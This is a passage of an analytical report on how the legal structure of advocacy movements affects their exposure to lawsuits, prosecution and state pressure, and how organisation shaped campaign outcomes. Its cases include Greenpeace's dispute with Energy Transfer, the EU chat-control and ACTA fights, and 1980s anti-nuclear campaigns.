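Four weeks later, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in its *Interlocutory judgment of 3 June 2026* (2026) that it could hear the case under ordinary Dutch law. Energy Transfer had filed its lawsuits in 2017 and 2019, and the directive does not apply to events before 2024. Ordinary Dutch law requires a connection to the Netherlands beyond financial loss. The court found one in Greenpeace International's staff, who had to coordinate the American defence from Amsterdam and had less time for their normal work.

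In August Gion ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any claim that the North Dakota lawsuit lacks a legal foundation, and barred it from seeking money to offset the verdict. The North Dakota Supreme Court left Greenpeace International free to pursue claims about the dismissed federal case and about what Energy Transfer said outside court. An American judge has no authority over a Dutch court, but he can penalize a defendant that disobeys him. Greenpeace International therefore has to weigh its Dutch claims against its position in North Dakota, where its appeal is about to begin.

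### What separation protected

Because Greenpeace's affiliates are legally separate, the judgment applies only to those Energy Transfer sued successfully. It does not cover Greenpeace Germany, which is the largest contributor to Greenpeace International, or the groups in Britain and France. If Greenpeace were a single organization, Energy Transfer could pursue all of its assets for the full $345 million.

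The court also treated the three defendants as separate. In January 2024 the judge refused to let Energy Transfer add an alter ego claim, so the company had to prove its case against each entity based on that entity's own conduct. As a result, Greenpeace International owes less than $1 million for the property damage and related claims, while Greenpeace Inc. owes $151 million.

Being a separate entity did little to shield Greenpeace Fund from liability. Organizations commonly keep fundraising and campaigning in separate entities to protect donations. According to EarthRights, the Fund did nothing at Standing Rock, yet it owes the same $64.4 million for defamation and interference as each of the other two Greenpeace defendants. In Greenpeace's *Brief ISO Motion for Reconsideration of 10 28 25 Opinion* (2025), the defendants object that two of them could owe such sums merely for being among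 the 500 signatories of a letter. The North Dakota Supreme Court may agree with them, but the Fund has already spent years in court.

Greenpeace International had its own legal identity and board and was based on a different continent from the protests, but its share of the judgment is roughly half of its 2025 income. It told the Amsterdam court that the cost of the American case had forced it to freeze hiring in the Netherlands. Those costs would remain even if it won the appeal.

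A judgment against the central body also affects affiliates that no one sued. They would have to choose between paying the damages and letting the central body fail. A creditor who could enforce the judgment might try to seize the Greenpeace trademarks, on which every affiliate depends.

Energy Transfer would struggle to collect in the Netherlands. No treaty obliges Dutch courts to enforce American money judgments, so the company would have to bring a new case there, and the judges could refuse to award damages that violated basic principles of Dutch law. The Amsterdam ruling did not address enforcement. The Rainbow Warrior may be harder still to reach, because Greenpeace Germany has lent money secured on the ship, and a secured lender normally gets its money from a ship's sale before other creditors do.

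Greenpeace's rules can also both help and hurt it in court. The Amsterdam judges treated as undisputed that Greenpeace International writes the strategic programme on which national organizations base their work. This helped Greenpeace International show that the lawsuits had harmed its work in the Netherlands. In another case, a plaintiff could cite the same programme as evidence that Greenpeace International directs its affiliates. Greenpeace can respond that national organizations design and carry out their own projects, but this argument is weaker when Greenpeace International lends them people or equipment.

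When activists boarded a Shell platform at sea in 2023, they set out from a ship operated by Greenpeace International, and Shell relied on that connection to sue the international body as well as Greenpeace UK. Shell dropped the case in 2024, which Greenpeace counts as a success, but the settlement included a £300,000 donation to a lifeboat charity and a promise to stay away from some Shell sites. TotalEnergies, by contrast, sued Greenpeace France over a report on the company's emissions and lost. Help from the centre can make a protest more effective, as Plourde found for cross-border problems, but it also gives a plaintiff a reason to sue the centre.

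### When governments cut the connection

Governments can harm a campaign without winning a lawsuit against it. India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act requires an organization to register before it accepts money from abroad, and the Home Ministry can suspend or cancel the registration. In a report leaked in 2014, India's Intelligence Bureau accused Greenpeace and other groups of slowing the economy by opposing coal mines, nuclear plants and genetically modified crops.

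India's home ministry blocked payments from Greenpeace International to Greenpeace India, but the Delhi High Court ordered it in January 2015 to release the money. In April the ministry suspended Greenpeace India's registration and froze the group's bank accounts, including those that held Indian donations. Greenpeace India warned that it could run out of money within a month. The High Court gave it access to its domestic donations in May, but the ministry cancelled its registration in September.

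Greenpeace India survived because most of its income came from supporters in India. An affiliate that depended on grants from Amsterdam would probably have closed. But domestic fundraising did not fully protect the group. In 2018 another agency froze its accounts while investigating whether it had received foreign money through a separate fundraising company. The group cut staff and closed two offices the following year.

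India tightened the law again in 2020. Organizations that receive foreign money can no longer pass it on to other Indian groups, and they may spend only 20% of it on administration, down from 50%. The ban on transfers makes it difficult for a national affiliate to make grants to smaller campaigns. An international centre has to find each group separately, and each group has to obtain its own registration.

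In May 2023 Russia declared Greenpeace International an "undesirable organization", which made it an offence to take part in its activities. Greenpeace Russia announced its closure the same day. Although it was a separate legal entity, its ties to the international body could now lead to prosecution. A group with its own name and only loose international ties might have been able to cut them and continue.

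### Prosecuting a network

Last Generation, a German climate group known for blocking roads, operated as a network of activists with few assets. Prosecutors used section 129 of the criminal code against it, which makes it a crime to form or join a criminal organization. A criminal organization is defined as more than two people who work together over an extended period, in pursuit of a common interest, to commit offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least two years in prison. The law explicitly does not require fixed roles, continuous membership or a developed structure. Founders and members can receive up to five years in prison.

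Prosecutors in Neuruppin, in Brandenburg, ordered the first searches in December 2022, after Last Generation activists had tampered with pipelines supplying an oil refinery. In May 2023 Bavarian authorities had police search 15 properties across Germany, froze accounts and took over the group's website. They suspected seven people of raising at least €1.4 million in donations to fund further offences. A notice on the seized website described Last Generation as a criminal organization, although no court had convicted anyone of belonging to one. The authorities later removed the notice. Investigators had also tapped the phone the group used to speak to journalists.

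Prosecutors in Neuruppin charged five Last Generation activists under section 129 in May 2024. Prosecutors in Munich charged others in 2025, including one of the group's best-known spokespeople. A German court must decide whether to admit such charges before a trial can begin, and legal scholars disagree about whether road blockades and property damage threaten public safety enough to justify the charges. By early 2025 the activists had dropped the Last Generation name and split into successor groups.

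Loose organization did not protect Last Generation from the law, because people can be liable for what they do together even if they have not registered an organization. The investigation alone gave the state access to the activists' homes, telephones and money. It also put donors at legal risk, because supporting a criminal organization is a separate offence. If a court accepted the prosecutors' view, people in many local groups could be liable, whereas a damages claim against one affiliate of a federation would normally be limited to that affiliate.

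### Injunctions against people nobody has identified

When a protest has no formal organizer, a company or public body can also ask an English court for an injunction against "persons unknown", which covers anybody who later does what it forbids. A protester who knowingly disobeys may face up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine for contempt of court, even if the protest itself would bring only a small fine.

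In 2021 National Highways, the company that runs England's main roads, obtained injunctions against blockades by the climate group Insulate Britain. That November the High Court jailed nine of the group's supporters for three to six months for breaching one of the injunctions. Oil companies and the builders of the HS2 railway obtained similar orders for their sites, and several airports did so in 2024, when Just Stop Oil threatened to disrupt summer flights.

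The UK Supreme Court confirmed in November 2023 that judges may issue injunctions that bind people they cannot yet identify. The case concerned Travellers' camps, but the High Court soon applied the ruling to protests. The claimant must show a compelling need, publicize the order and disclose arguments against it, and the judge must limit the order's area and duration. In January 2024 the High Court gave the fuel company Valero a five-year injunction with yearly reviews.

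These safeguards help less than they seem to, because someone has to appear in court to use them. Anyone who becomes a named defendant to oppose the injunction risks paying the claimant's legal costs. An established organization can take that risk for its supporters, but a network has no obvious volunteer, so the company often gets its order unopposed.

### Subpoenas and arrests over AI

Legal pressure on AI campaigners has so far mostly been demands for documents and criminal charges against individuals. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Its lawyers subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized the company, and NBC News counted at least seven recipients by October.

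OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a three-person group that had worked on a California AI safety law. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The company also asked the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, for details of its funding and its communications about OpenAI's restructuring. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, later reported that insurers would not cover the group because of the dispute.

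OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that the company had good reason to ask who was funding and coordinating its critics. Encode denied that Musk had funded it. A litigant may legitimately investigate whether its opponent is behind an apparently independent group, but messages about a state bill are much less relevant to Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

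Asset separation is no defence against subpoenas like OpenAI's, because the company did not accuse the nonprofits of anything or ask them for damages. Anti-SLAPP laws are also of limited use, since they mainly help defendants get claims dismissed. Recipients face legal fees, lost time and the worry that private conversations will become public. The burden is heaviest for small groups, which may have no lawyer on staff.

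American subpoenas cover documents that the recipient possesses or controls, wherever their authors live. If a federation's American affiliate can open the whole movement's chat archive, a plaintiff may be able to obtain messages by campaigners in Berlin or Nairobi. To prevent this, the affiliates would have to separate their records as well as their bank accounts, which would make it harder to work together.

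From late 2024, members of the protest group Stop AI repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and local prosecutors charged several of them with misdemeanours. The defendants wanted to argue that the danger from AI made their blockades necessary. In November 2025 an investigator from the city's public defender's office walked onto a stage where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was about to speak and served a subpoena for him to testify at their trial.

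The subpoena brought Stop AI international coverage, which a fine on the organization might not have done. But a criminal record stays with the individual protester, who can lose a job or a visa because of it, and no arrangement of legal entities can transfer it to the movement. Organized groups can at least pay for a defence. Bigda reports in *Justice for Sagunto 11* that a Spanish court acquitted 11 Greenpeace activists over a protest against fossil gas at a port. They too faced charges personally, but they had the support of a large organization.

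### Comparing the five structures

| Structure | What a damages claim can reach | How a government can apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Single organization with branches | All of its money, unless separate entities hold some of it | Closing one branch; cutting it off from the central budget |
| Federation under a brand licence | The affiliate at fault; the centre and the name if the centre took part | Blocking grants; banning the central body |
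| Federation governed by members' votes | The affiliate at fault; the central body if it took part | Blocking grants; forcing a group to leave |
| Coalition with a small secretariat | Any partner that joined in the harmful act or statement | Pressure on individual partners |
| Network with no legal centre | Individuals and whatever funds they manage | Arrests, searches and injunctions |

A single organization has the most to lose from one large judgment. It can limit that risk by dividing its money among several companies, as ControlAI does in Britain and the United States. Sharing a chief executive does not by itself merge the companies, but the protection would be weaker if staff moved money between them without records or treated one company's decisions as binding on the other. Central leadership also helps in a lawsuit because one legal team can decide quickly whether to settle.

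A federation under a brand licence protects affiliates from one another's liabilities better than it protects the central body. A plaintiff who wants money or wants to disrupt the whole movement has reason to sue the body that coordinates it. The central body could reduce this risk by keeping the trademark in a separate foundation that runs no campaigns, as the Danish foundation does with the Smiling Sun. Greenpeace Fund's experience suggests that a plaintiff would try to sue the foundation too, so it would need its own board and would have to stay out of protests.

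Friends of the Earth International has less to lose from a lawsuit against its central body, which holds comparatively little money. If a judgment bankrupted the international office, the Dutch member, Milieudefensie, could carry on under its own name. However, the office could also give less help to an affiliate in trouble. Greenpeace International could divert staff to a case lasting nearly a decade, but few secretariats of member-led federations could do the same.

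Coalition members keep their money, names and decisions separate, but a joint statement can still create a shared legal risk. More than 500 organizations signed BankTrack's letter, and hardly any became defendants. Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace, which had money, a famous name and staff at the protests. A coalition should therefore check the facts in its letters as carefully as its richest member would, since a careless sentence drafted by a small partner may lead to a lawsuit against another member.

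A network without assets is an unattractive target for a damages claim. Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace and Red Warrior, an informal protest group, and a court brief by Greenpeace (2026) shows that the final judgment leaves out Red Warrior and two individual defendants. But governments and companies that want to stop a protest can prosecute the participants or obtain an injunction even if the network has no money, and the activists have to pay for their defense from their own savings.

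A legal defence fund can help if it exists before the arrests. But as Last Generation's donations show, a network that collects enough money to protect its members also has an account that the state can freeze. The fund is more likely to remain available if it is held by an independent entity that pays only lawyers and does not finance protests.

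## Winning national and European decisions

Sociologists have argued for fifty years about whether organization helps campaigns change what governments do. Much of the argument starts from William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975).

### What organization won for 53 American groups

Gamson drew 53 groups at random from the hundreds that had challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945. They ranged from trade unions to a league of cyclists that wanted better roads. Gamson recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of its supporters, and whether those supporters gained "new advantages", such as higher wages or a new law. According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, 58% of the groups achieved at least one of these two outcomes. Fuller, a sociologist who reviewed the same evidence,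 puts the share that won new advantages at 49%.

A group counted as centralized if one leader or a central committee dominated it. It counted as bureaucratic if it had a written constitution or charter, a membership list and at least three internal levels. Gamson also recorded that 43% of the groups formally split.

Centralized and bureaucratic groups both did better than the rest. Opponents accepted 71% of the bureaucratic groups and 28% of the others. The gap was smaller for new advantages, which 62% of the bureaucratic groups won, compared with 38% of the others. With 24 bureaucratic groups and 29 others, chance alone would produce this smaller gap roughly one time in ten. Most groups that stayed together won some new advantages, while most of those that split won none.

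John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross reanalysed the data in 1981 and confirmed that groups that split did worse. But they found that centralization and bureaucracy helped a group gain acceptance, not win new advantages. The textbook attributes this to officials being able to negotiate more easily with a group that has an identifiable leader, but meeting a group does not commit officials to changing the law. The finding about splits is also hard to interpret, because a group that is already losing has more to quarrel about.

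Gamson's categories are little help in deciding where a federation should place its power. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth International would both count as bureaucratic because they have charters, formal members and several levels, while Fridays for Future would not. The comparison in the data is therefore between formal organizations and looser groups, all working inside one country before 1945.

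In *The Weakness of Organization* (1980), Jack Goldstone used the same 53 groups to argue that organization hardly mattered. Goldstone found that groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power rarely succeeded. Among groups that only wanted a change in policy, neither organization nor tactics affected whether they won or how long it took. Their successes came during national crises, such as wars and depressions, when governments needed cooperation or had already lost control of events.

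Gamson disputed this, and so did Homer Steedly and John Foley. According to the essay *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?*, Steedly and Foley's own reanalysis had found that strong partnerships with non-rival groups were among the best predictors of success. That finding favours coalitions, although groups that look likely to win also attract partners.

Even if Goldstone is right, a group has to exist when the crisis comes. The textbook describes a study of 15 organizations campaigning for homeless people, in which all five successful ones had lasted at least a year, met regularly and kept campaigning. But Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor people win concessions by disrupting institutions, and that leaders who put their effort into building membership organizations end up discouraging disruption. A campaign waiting for a crisis therefore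 needs enough organization to survive, but it may lose its power if it works mainly on surviving.

### Reactors in four democracies

In a 1986 article, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared campaigns against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The campaigns began at about the same time, made similar demands and relied heavily on loosely connected local groups. Their results differed widely, so Kitschelt looked for the cause in the political institutions each campaign faced.

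He asked how open each state was to new demands. A state is more open if it has several competitive parties, a legislature that can defy the government and regular ways for outside groups to be heard. He also asked how well each state could carry out its policies. That depends on how centralized the state is, how much it controls the energy industry and how readily courts can stop it.

| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out policy? | How campaigners mostly worked | Position by the mid-1980s |
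|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Parties and a referendum | Parliament had promised to close all reactors by 2010 |
| United States | Yes | Less so | Hearings, lawsuits and state ballots | Stricter rules, long delays and many cancelled reactors |
| France | No | Yes | Demonstrations and site occupations | Building continued with few changes |
| West Germany | No | Less so | Demonstrations, occupations and lawsuits | Long delays, but the government still supported nuclear power |

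Institutions shaped the campaigners' methods and results. American campaigners put nuclear questions on the ballot in several states in 1976, and according to the textbook, this led more members of Congress to take antinuclear positions. French and German campaigners had no such ballot, so more of them went to the building sites. German campaigners could also go to court. An administrative court stopped construction at Wyhl in 1977, and although a higher court later allowed it, the reactor was never built.

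Kitschelt compares four countries, each with a different combination of institutions, so any other difference between the countries could explain the results equally well. France, for example, had little coal and a state-owned utility that built reactors to standard designs. American utilities cancelled many orders because construction costs were rising and electricity demand had slowed. The comparison explains why campaigners chose different methods more convincingly than it measures what they achieved.

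Later events in Germany reversed part of the ranking. Antinuclear activists helped found the Green party, which entered the national parliament in 1983 under a voting system that gives seats to any party with 5% of the vote. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but within days of the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, it ordered the oldest ones to shut. Two weeks later the Greens won enough votes to lead the state of Baden-Württemberg, where Wyhl is. Parliament voted that summer to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

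Sweden missed its 2010 deadline, lifted its ban on new reactors the same year and still runs six.

Of the four countries, only Germany responded to Fukushima by ending nuclear power. This fits both Goldstone's emphasis on crises and Kitschelt's on institutions. The disaster determined when Germany acted, and the country already had an antinuclear party large enough to govern and a phase-out law to build on. The German movement had never had a strong national headquarters. Its local groups could instead use the country's many courts, state governments and parliaments, which a single office in the capital would have struggled to cover.

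### Governments at home and a parliament in Brussels

The European Commission proposes EU laws, which then usually need the agreement of both the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote. A campaign therefore has to persuade both national ministers, who answer to voters at home, and members of the European Parliament (MEPs), who negotiate the wording in Brussels.

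European Digital Rights (EDRi) divides its work in the same way. EDRi's *Victories* describes a network of 44 organizations, which is in effect a coalition. The Brussels office reads drafts, suggests amendments and briefs MEPs. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms*, the office relies on its members to monitor developments in their countries and to supply expertise.

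*Nothing Succeeds like Access?* (Fogarty, 2010) studied 35 international advocacy groups and found that those with formal, bureaucratic structures were more likely to lobby international institutions or seek accreditation, regardless of their budget, age or ideology. The study measured what the groups tried to do, so it doesn't show whether their lobbying worked. Three digital rights campaigns show more closely what each level contributed.

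### ACTA

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty on enforcing copyrights and trademarks. The EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries negotiated it largely in secret, and critics feared that it would push internet providers to police their customers. The EU and 22 of its member states signed it on 26 January 2012. On 4 July the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, and it never took effect in the EU.

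EDRi and its allies in Brussels had followed the treaty for years. They analysed leaked drafts and briefed the five parliamentary committees that had to give an opinion, and all five recommended rejection. A national group based in Warsaw or Sofia could hardly have followed that many committees.

In January 2012, tens of thousands of people protested against ACTA in Polish cities in freezing weather. The Brussels office could not have mobilized them, but Polish digital-rights groups could explain the treaty in Polish and challenge their own ministers over signing it. Prime Minister Donald Tusk at first defended the treaty, then suspended its ratification on 3 February and later urged conservative colleagues in Europe to reject it. Germany postponed signing. After protests in many other European cities on 11 February, MEPs from countries that had never debated ACTA had to answer for it to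 their own voters.

The campaigners were also lucky with their timing. On 18 January, eight days before the signing, Wikipedia and thousands of other websites had gone dark to protest against two American copyright bills, SOPA and PIPA. Google also protested on its home page. Millions of people had therefore just learned to see copyright enforcement as a threat to the internet, and large companies had paid for much of the publicity. The European Parliament had gained the power to block such treaties only at the end of 2009, and many MEPs were keen to use it.

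The procedure also favoured a loosely organized movement. Parliament could accept or reject ACTA but not amend it, so every group in every country could make the same demand for rejection, and none had to negotiate a compromise on behalf of the others.

### The data-retention case

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required every member state to make telephone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications for six months to two years. The records showed whom people contacted, when and from where, but not what they said. Lobbying in Brussels had failed to stop the directive, and a Brussels office had almost no way to challenge it in court. A private organization can normally sue the EU over a law only if the law affects it directly and individually, and it has about two months to do so.

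However, a national court can ask the EU's Court of Justice whether an EU law is valid. Digital Rights Ireland, a small group run largely by volunteers, sued the Irish government in 2006. In 2010 the Irish High Court allowed the group to argue on behalf of the public's privacy as well as its own. The court also refused the government's request to make the group put up money in advance for the state's legal costs, a requirement that could have ended the case. In Austria, campaigners signed up more than 11,000 people to challenge the national law implementing the directive. A telecommunications employee and the government of Carinthia brought separate challenges.

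Judges in both countries sent questions to the Court of Justice, which joined the cases. On 8 April 2014 it declared the directive invalid. It objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime, and set no adequate limits on when the authorities could look at the records.

The Brussels office could not have brought either case, but it could compare how the directive worked in different countries. EDRi published its own evaluation in 2011, while the Commission was conducting an official one. A national group knows one country's police and telephone companies, so it would have found this comparison much harder.

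Having many national groups also increases the chance that one of them finds a willing judge. If five groups each have a one-in-five chance of persuading a court to refer a question, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. In Germany, almost 35,000 people joined a case against the national data-retention law. The Constitutional Court struck that law down in 2010 but did not refer the EU directive behind it, which survived until the Irish and Austrian cases. The advantage of several attempts ends at the Court of Justice, because its answer binds every country. A badly prepared case can lose for everyone, so national groups have a reason to coordinate before they sue.

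The delay in Dublin probably helped Digital Rights Ireland. The judges based their ruling on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became legally binding only in December 2009, more than three years after the group sued. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies began in June 2013, a month before the hearing. The ruling's detailed legal reasoning does not depend on the disclosures, but by the time of the hearing few people still thought that stored records were harmless.

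Telecommunications companies disliked the cost of storing the data, but they did not lead the cases, so industry support explains less here than it does with ACTA. The victory was incomplete, because the ruling did not automatically cancel the national laws passed under the directive, and each law again needed a challenger in its own country. Britain replaced its rules within about three months, but Ireland did not overhaul its law until 2022.

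### Chat control and Germany's vote

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online, which opponents call "chat control". The original draft would have allowed authorities to order messaging services to scan private messages, including end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Services would have had to check encrypted messages on the user's device before encrypting them, a method known as client-side scanning. Supporters want to find images of abuse and adults who approach children for sex. Opponents object that the scanning would cover people who are not suspected of any crime and make every device less secure.

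EDRi's office and national groups both worked against the proposal from the start. By the end of 2023, EDRi and its partners had gathered more than 200,000 signatures, won the support of over 130 civil-society groups, and brought 23 volunteers from across Europe to the Parliament. When the responsible European commissioner visited a conference of German interior ministers in Berlin, the German alliance Chatkontrolle Stoppen organized a protest there. EDRi and 81 other organizations sent a joint letter to the EU governments. Statewatch's *Statement to EU countries* lists groups for journalists and sex workers among the signatories, and a coalition of digital-rights specialists alone could not claim to represent these people.

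The European Parliament opposed mass scanning in November 2023, but EU governments could not agree. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, reports that sponsors withdrew a compromise in 2024 because most governments would not support it. Denmark tried again to reach an agreement in 2025.

That August a 30-year-old Danish software engineer, who gave only his first name, Joachim, spent a weekend building Fight Chat Control, a website that helped visitors email their MEPs and national officials from their own accounts. Naked Capitalism's *How a One-Man Grassroots Campaign Scuppered the EU's Latest Plan* (2025), which draws on reporting by Politico, gives Joachim's count of nearly 2.5 million visitors by early October and his estimate of several million emails. The Polish government responded publicly, and Irish legislators raised the issue in parliament. An EU diplomat told Politico that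 some countries had become more hesitant at least partly because of the campaign.

Joachim's website is hard to fit into any explanation based on how a movement divides its powers. He had no board, staff or affiliates, and paid the costs himself. Yet the site connected politicians with people whose votes they need, as national groups usually do. EDRi's head of policy, Ella Jakubowska, thought it had raised the issue in countries with little or no previous debate. It also caused problems for other campaigners. Eurochild, a children's rights network that supported the proposal, complained that policymakers were answering its messages with automated replies.

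Germany mattered more than any other country. A law in the Council needs the votes of 15 governments that represent at least 65% of the EU's population, so governments with more than 35% can block it. The seven other countries that Naked Capitalism lists as opponents had only about 19%, and Germany, with almost 19% of its own, raised the total to about 37%. In October 2025 the German justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said that Germany would not agree to random monitoring of chats, and Denmark dropped the planned vote.

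Joachim's emails arrived in the weeks when the German government was deciding, after German groups had worked on the issue for more than three years, so neither the emails nor the groups' work explains Germany's position alone. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a report that the Council adopted a position without compulsory scanning in November. The position kept voluntary scanning, which opponents feared would become compulsory in practice.

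### The votes on voluntary scanning

The dispute in 2026 has mainly been about voluntary scanning. Since 2021, a temporary exemption from EU privacy law had let companies scan unencrypted messages, and it was due to expire on 3 April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Question before the Parliament | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Extend the exemption to August 2027, with limits | 458 | 103 | 63 | Became the Parliament's position for talks with the Council |
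| 26 March | Approve the Commission's proposed extension | 228 | 311 | 92 | Failed, so the exemption expired |
| July | Treat a new Council text as urgent | 331 | 304 | 11 | Passed |
| 9 July | Reject the Council text | 314 | 276 | 17 | Failed, because rejection needed 360 votes |

European Parliament press releases, including *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), report the first two votes. HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records the vote on urgency, and the European Parliament's publication of the same title gives the 9 July result.

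The campaign can win even when large technology companies oppose it. On encryption, it has several allies in industry. Signal had threatened to leave the EU rather than weaken its service, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, belongs to the steering committee that wrote the Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* (2025). On voluntary scanning, the biggest companies oppose it. To Vima's *EU Parliament Rejects Child Sexual Abuse Material CSAM Scanning Law* reports that Meta, Google and Microsoft pressed MEPs to extend the exemption in March, as did the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and four members of the Commission. The Parliament let the exemption expire anyway.

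In July, however, the campaign lost on voluntary scanning and won on encryption. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026), MEPs needed 360 votes to reject or amend the Council's text. An amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted messages reached that number, but the proposal to reject the text did not. The governments accepted the amended exemption two weeks later, and it does not cover services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Both results matched what companies wanted, since many also favored protecting encryption and the largest opposed ending voluntary scanning.

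The voting rules explain the July defeat at least as well as industry does. More MEPs voted to reject the text than to keep it, which would have been enough in March, but in July opponents needed an absolute majority. They fell 46 votes short, and 112 of the Parliament's 719 members did not take part. In the ALDE Party's *The fight for child protection and online privacy continues*, one liberal MEP complained that holding the vote on the last day of the July session made an absolute majority "incredibly difficult" to reach. Chance had helped the campaign in March, when an amendment against scanning unknown material passed by a single vote, according to the former Pirate MEP Patrick Breyer.

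National groups could have helped with attendance by making absent MEPs explain themselves at home, while the Brussels office was better placed to anticipate the procedural threat. But both sides divide the work in a similar way. Eurochild works in Brussels, and Murphy (2026), in *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules*, reports that Ireland's Children's Rights Alliance urged the Irish government to use its turn chairing the Council to secure a permanent law. Working at both levels may be necessary to win in the EU, but because both sides do it, it cannot explain why one beats the other.

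Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission are now trying to agree on permanent rules. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that their sixth round of political talks, in September, ended without an agreement on scanning. MEPs want to limit searches to specific users and known material, and to require a judge's approval. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable summarized in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known and new material and for adults grooming children.

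*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes an Irish plan to bypass the Parliament's negotiators and approach the leaders of its political groups, although Ireland denied having contacted them. Campaigners in Brussels can warn MEPs about such a plan. In Berlin, Chatkontrolle Stoppen has used a disagreement inside the German government. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the alliance wrote to Hubig on 1 December to remind her of Germany's promise, because the conservative-led interior ministry was supporting voluntary scanning in the talks. To do this, the alliance had to know which German minister might restrain another.

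Encryption is also in dispute again. The German Bar Association warns that a new Irish proposal would remove the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could let companies scan messages on people's devices. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

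The next round of talks is on 8 December. Lithuania takes over the Council's chair in January, and *Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026) cites a Brussels source who says Lithuania does not plan to spend any effort on the issue. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption will still let companies scan unencrypted messages until April 2028. Governments that want scanning can therefore wait, while opponents of scanning would have to assemble another majority before the next extension.

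## Winning treaties and international agreements

A treaty binds only the states that join it, whereas EU law can bind governments that voted against it. A campaign for an international agreement may therefore need the consent of governments that have good reason to refuse, including some that do not let their citizens protest. In the 1980s, campaigners against nuclear weapons faced such a government in the Soviet Union.

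### Five campaigns against the arms race

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles in five Western European countries from late 1983, unless arms talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union was already deploying SS-20 missiles, which could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO's plan gave European peace groups a deployment to oppose together and a deadline for stopping it.

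| Campaign | Form | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) | British membership organization with local groups | Britain should give up its nuclear weapons and refuse American ones |
| Interchurch Peace Council (IKV) | Dutch church council with local groups | Remove nuclear weapons from the world, starting with the Netherlands |
| European Nuclear Disarmament (END) | Network based on a shared appeal, with yearly conventions | A Europe free of nuclear weapons, from Poland to Portugal |
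| Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign | American local groups with a small national office | Both superpowers should stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons |
| International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) | Federation of national medical groups | An end to the arms race, because medicine could not cope with a nuclear war |

These campaigns shared speakers, literature and dates for demonstrations, and historians often treat them as one movement, but their demands differed. CND wanted Britain to disarm whatever other countries did, while the Freeze wanted both superpowers to halt the arms race together. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, traces the Freeze's demand to 1979, when the researcher Randall Forsberg told American peace groups that most of the public would support a halt if it applied to the Soviet Union too.

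British and Dutch campaigners could ask their governments to refuse to host missiles. Those missiles were meant for Europe, so American campaigners needed a different demand, and they called for a nuclear freeze. In 1982 voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. The campaign's national office was short of money, but local groups had started putting the question on ballots before the first national conference.

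CND grew from a few thousand national members in 1979 to about 90,000 in 1984. IKV's local groups could reach churchgoers who would never have joined a protest organization, and in October 1983 about 550,000 people, almost 4% of the Dutch population, demonstrated in The Hague. END's conventions brought together activists from many countries but could not give CND or IKV instructions.

### What IPPNW gained and paid

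IPPNW was the only one of the five with an official Soviet affiliate. Its first two presidents were cardiologists, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Yevgeny Chazov, who treated Leonid Brezhnev and belonged to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Soviet state suppressed independent peace groups, so any Soviet affiliate of IPPNW needed the state's approval.

Chazov's position gave the federation access that other Western campaigners lacked. In 1982 Soviet state television broadcast a discussion in which American and Soviet doctors explained how little medicine could do after a nuclear attack. In December 1985 Lown met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and urged him to extend the halt in nuclear tests that the Soviet Union had begun that August. Gorbachev extended it several times, although the United States kept testing. Some of his advisers also wanted the halt extended, so the meeting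 may have made little difference.

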